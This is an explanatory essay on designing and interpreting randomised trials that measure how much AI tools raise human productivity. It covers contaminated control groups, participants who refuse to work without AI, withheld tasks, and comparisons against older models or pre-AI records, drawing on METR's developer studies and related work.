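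> We asked control students not to use generative AI, including AI summaries in search results. They worked at home without supervision. We recorded pastes and saved drafts in both groups, and ran the same AI-text detector on every essay. These checks can't show whether someone took ideas from a chatbot on another device. In the treatment group, 180 of the 200 students (90%) used the chatbot. We estimate that 10% of the control group used AI (95% confidence interval: 5% to 15%), after correcting for detector errors that we measured in a supervised pilot. Another 24 control students said they had seen an AI summary in search results, but we don't count them as AI users. All 400 students finished, and we excluded nobody. Access to the chatbot raised scores by 4.8 points (95% confidence interval: 2.8 to 6.8). We estimate a benefit of 6.0 points for students who would use AI only if assigned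 to the treatment group. That estimate would be 5.6 points if 5% of the control group used AI and 7.4 points if 25% did. We chose this analysis before seeing the results.

For a safety test, the statement should also give the largest benefit the trial can't rule out, at both the estimated contamination rate and the highest plausible one. It should specify which AI tools the researchers blocked, and whether participants could work on the task or look things up between sessions.

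Publishing every detail of the checks could help future participants evade them. For other sensitive information, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in its public report. The same approach would work for details of the checks.

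## What if people will not work without AI?

Even if everyone in the control group follows the rules, the results can mislead, because the people who agree to work without AI may no longer be typical. Students who write everything with a chatbot might decline to join the essay trial once they hear that they have an even chance of going without it. Suppose the university wants to know how much a chatbot would raise the scores of 1,000 students. The gain would be four points for 600 of them and nine points for the other 400, who already rely on one, so the average is six. If half of the 400 decline, even a perfectly run trial of the remaining 800 students would find an average gain of only 5.25 points.

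When people decline to join a study because they might have to work without AI, they create a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Random assignment can't remove it, since people decline before they are assigned. Asking people before assignment to promise to work without AI keeps the two groups alike, but it can make both groups less like everyone else.

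### METR's two studies of programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first study, which ran before refusal became a serious problem. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI, not even code completion by a language model. Screen recordings let the researchers check compliance.

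Tasks took 19% longer when the researchers allowed AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

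METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without it, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

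METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Based on interviews and surveys, it thinks developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but the lower pay probably contributed. Because the pay and the AI tools changed together, the study can't show how much each mattered.

AI agents made time harder to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers also said that the finished code differed in quality between the conditions, or that they wrote more tests or documentation in one than in the other, which would make a difference in hours hard to interpret.

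### How withheld tasks shrink the measured benefit

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would cut that time by 10% on six of them and by 50% on the other four.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14.8 | 26% |
| All but two of those where AI helps most | 16 | 12.8 | 20% |
| Only the six where AI helps least | 12 | 10.8 | 10% |

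In every row, the trial correctly measures the effect of AI on the submitted tasks, but not on the tasks that were left out. METR thinks its second study understated the benefit of AI partly for this reason, and partly because the developers who declined to take part were probably those who expected the most from it. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been missing, which limits the error, but researchers are often most interested in the people who use AI most.

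METR's argument assumes that developers know where AI helps them. The first study gives some reason to doubt this, because its developers were wrong about whether AI made them faster, but they could still have been right about which tasks it suited best. The blogger TFD (2026) tested this with the second study's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This is weak support for METR's argument, since TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it made the difference larger, and didn't calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

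TFD also tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and developers. If half of all tasks and developers were absent, and the absent developers resembled the participant whom AI helped most, the time saved would rise from 6% to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect, but 20% is still not an upper limit, because the missing developers might gain more than anyone who took part.

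Unfinished tasks cause a different error, because developers abandon them after random assignment. Suppose a developer has eight tasks in each condition, four that would take one hour without AI and four that would take three. AI saves 20% on all of them, so the averages should be 2 hours without AI and 1.6 with it. If the developer gives up on two of the long no-AI tasks, that condition's average falls to about 1.67 hours and AI seems to save only 4%. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take, as Becker and colleagues did, would correct the error in this example, but it wouldn't help if developers abandoned tasks because they were harder than expected.

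Researchers can measure some of this selection. They could ask developers to list all their work for the coming week, with forecasts, before choosing which tasks to submit. Comparing the forecasts for submitted and withheld tasks would show how different the withheld tasks were. Researchers could also report how many people withdrew after learning that they might have to work without AI.

### Changing the tasks, the pay or the unit of assignment

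If researchers choose the tasks, developers can't withhold any, but they can still decline to take part. The choice of task can also determine the result. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment that found a 56% speedup when programmers built a basic web server, a self-contained exercise. Models have probably learned from many similar examples. The projects in METR's first study averaged over a million lines of code, and working on them takes knowledge that building a basic server doesn't test.

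METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Someone who refuses to do half their normal work without AI might agree to go without it for a day. If the second study's tasks took two hours on average, as the first study's did, paying for 800 of them would cost about $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. The pay needed to recruit people may also keep rising. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, because nobody had to pay and a language model estimated the salaries. Higher pay would bring in some reluctant people, but a one-day study can't show how people reorganise their work around AI over several months.

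Another option is to assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, because all of their tasks are done under the same condition. But anyone in the control group has to give up AI completely, so more people will refuse. The study is also less precise than METR's original design, which compared each developer's AI tasks with the same developer's other tasks, because it compares different programmers, who vary a great deal in speed.

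### Comparing people who get AI earlier and later

Researchers can avoid taking AI away from anyone if some people get it later than others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applies a method called difference-in-differences to records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. With this method, if output rises from 100 to 130 at firms that adopt a tool, and from 100 to 110 over the same period at firms that haven't yet adopted it, the tool's estimated effect is the extra 20.

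After firms adopted AI agents, programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more sets of changes for review. Yet the number of finished pieces of work didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review had become a bottleneck. A two-hour task done by one person would not reveal this, so studying firms as they adopt AI has advantages beyond avoiding people's refusal to work without it.

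The method assumes that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took. That is plausible, but firms that adopt early may also be better managed. Randomly assigning the start dates would remove that doubt. Programmers at a firm without an official tool can still use personal chatbots, which would contaminate the control group. The comparison also disappears once every firm has adopted AI, so this design suits new tools better than ones people already have.

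### Comparing a new model with an older one

People who refuse to work without AI may be willing to work with an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of working time for the same task, which was to make a program for training AI run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

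The pilot didn't measure how much either model helped compared with no AI. The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, which recommends comparing successive models, raises two other problems. People stop doing some tasks by hand once a model automates them, so the comparison may use tasks that no one does anymore. AI companies also train new models on valuable work that is easy to check, and researchers tend to choose the same kind of work for their tests. The measured speedup could therefore be larger than the speedup people get in their jobs.

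### Using old records of unaided work

The same essay suggests timing people as they use the latest AI on tasks that others have already completed without it. It proposes measuring AI's contribution in hours of work by an unassisted engineer in 2022. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000. But old tasks become less relevant, and AI can now do many of them alone. Some may also be in the models' training data.

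Anthropic used records from an earlier exercise as a control group. In that exercise, a team without Claude had needed 361 minutes for four tasks, and a team with Claude had needed 181. Claude Opus 4.7 later completed the same four tasks alone in under ten minutes. One team is a very small control group, but only an enormous error could explain a 37-fold difference between that team without Claude and the model alone. Such a record would be almost useless for measuring an effect of 20%.

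Even a large set of records can be imprecise. METR uses human completion times to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete with a given reliability, and treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the recorded times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the estimate of how fast horizons have been growing changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Old records may be better for tracking progress than for measuring the size of AI's benefit at any one time.

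Using records of ordinary output requires still more assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The earlier period also includes two years after ChatGPT's release, so it isn't a clean record of work without AI.

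### Is "no AI" still the right comparison?

If hardly anyone works without AI, a no-AI control group may seem unrealistic. On this view, researchers should measure only what new AI adds to the tools people already have.

The comparison can also be hard to interpret, because people do different work once they have AI. METR (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the programmer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the programmer uses the time saved to write eight of them.

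The tasks that filled the programmer's eight-hour day before AI would now take six hours, an uplift of 33% (8/6). The tasks that fill the day now would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50% (12/8). The increase in the value of the programmer's work is between these two figures. METR illustrates this by measuring value as the square root of documents times pull requests, which rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. In the second row of the table, a pull request took five hours before AI and now takes one.

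| Effect of AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Pull requests five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

As AI improves, estimates of its value depend more on which tasks researchers choose. Asking how long today's work would take without AI exaggerates its value, because people now do things that weren't worth doing before. Timing people on tasks from 2021 gives too low an estimate, since it leaves out the work that AI has made worthwhile. Both claims assume that people know where AI helps and choose their tasks accordingly. Technical workers in METR's survey reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, which is consistent with this pattern.

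People who defend the no-AI comparison reply that a rising baseline hides the total change. Suppose each of five successive models makes people 20% faster than the one before. A study comparing each new model with the last would find a modest gain, but people would become about 2.5 times as fast overall (1.2⁵). Researchers could multiply the five results, but small errors would compound. If the gain at each step were 10%, people would be 1.6 times as fast overall, and at 30% they would be 3.7 times as fast. Researchers would also need one no-AI study to measure the first model's effect.

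The same difficulty affects estimates of how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR studied this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers were already using AI during that earlier period, so the figure doesn't measure AI's total contribution. Outsiders can't easily recalculate it with a different baseline, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

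The two sides are mostly thinking of different decisions.

| Decision | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Should a firm replace its AI assistant? | The new assistant against the current one |
| How much risk would releasing this model add? | The new model against AI that people can already get |
| How much protection does society need against misuse of AI? | The best available AI against no AI |
| Is AI speeding up research? | Research now against a fixed earlier period |
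| Could a hospital cope if its AI system failed? | Its present staff with AI against the same staff without it |

AI developers need to know both the added risk and the total risk. A practical compromise is to give control groups the same older model in every trial. Participants would accept it more readily than no AI, and unlike "existing AI" it wouldn't improve from year to year. A model with downloadable weights would be best, because its developer couldn't withdraw it. But participants will eventually find that model frustrating too, and some will secretly use a better one.

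### Regular users may do worse than people who never had AI

Even people who agree to work without AI may not perform as people did before it existed. One developer in METR's second study compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone used to AI might work more slowly without it, or give up sooner, than a person who had never had it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether even brief AI use has this effect in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, people recruited through Prolific solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had a chatbot that had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who lost the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for those who had never had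 it. They also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded people. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and solving three was much easier with a chatbot. This excluded 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people with weak math skills. A second experiment excluded people based on a test they took before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Secret AI use in the control group might also have contributed to the gap.

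The second result is more trustworthy, and it suggests a small loss after about ten minutes of AI use. It doesn't show whether the loss lasts or grows over years, and people may have done worse only because they were annoyed that the help had stopped. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers did worst, but they chose to use it that way and may have differed from the rest to begin with.

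If regular users do lose some skill or patience, a trial will show a larger benefit than a comparison with people from 2022 would. Suppose the essay trial's control students average 60 points because they are out of practice, but would have averaged 62 if chatbots had never existed. If the treatment group averages 68, the trial will show a gain of eight points, although chatbots have raised scores by only six compared with a world without them. Withheld tasks cause an error in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which error is larger.

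For the hospital in the table, eight points would be the right kind of answer, because the hospital needs to know how its present staff would manage if the system failed tomorrow. Researchers who want to know what AI has added since 2022 could give both groups a few practice sessions without AI before the trial. This would help people who are rusty, but not those who never learned to do the task unaided. Asking everyone beforehand how often they use AI would show whether regular users in the control group do worse than the others, although regular users may also differ in other ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends measuring effort in both groups, for example by logging how long participants are active, which could show whether control participants were working slowly or had stopped trying.
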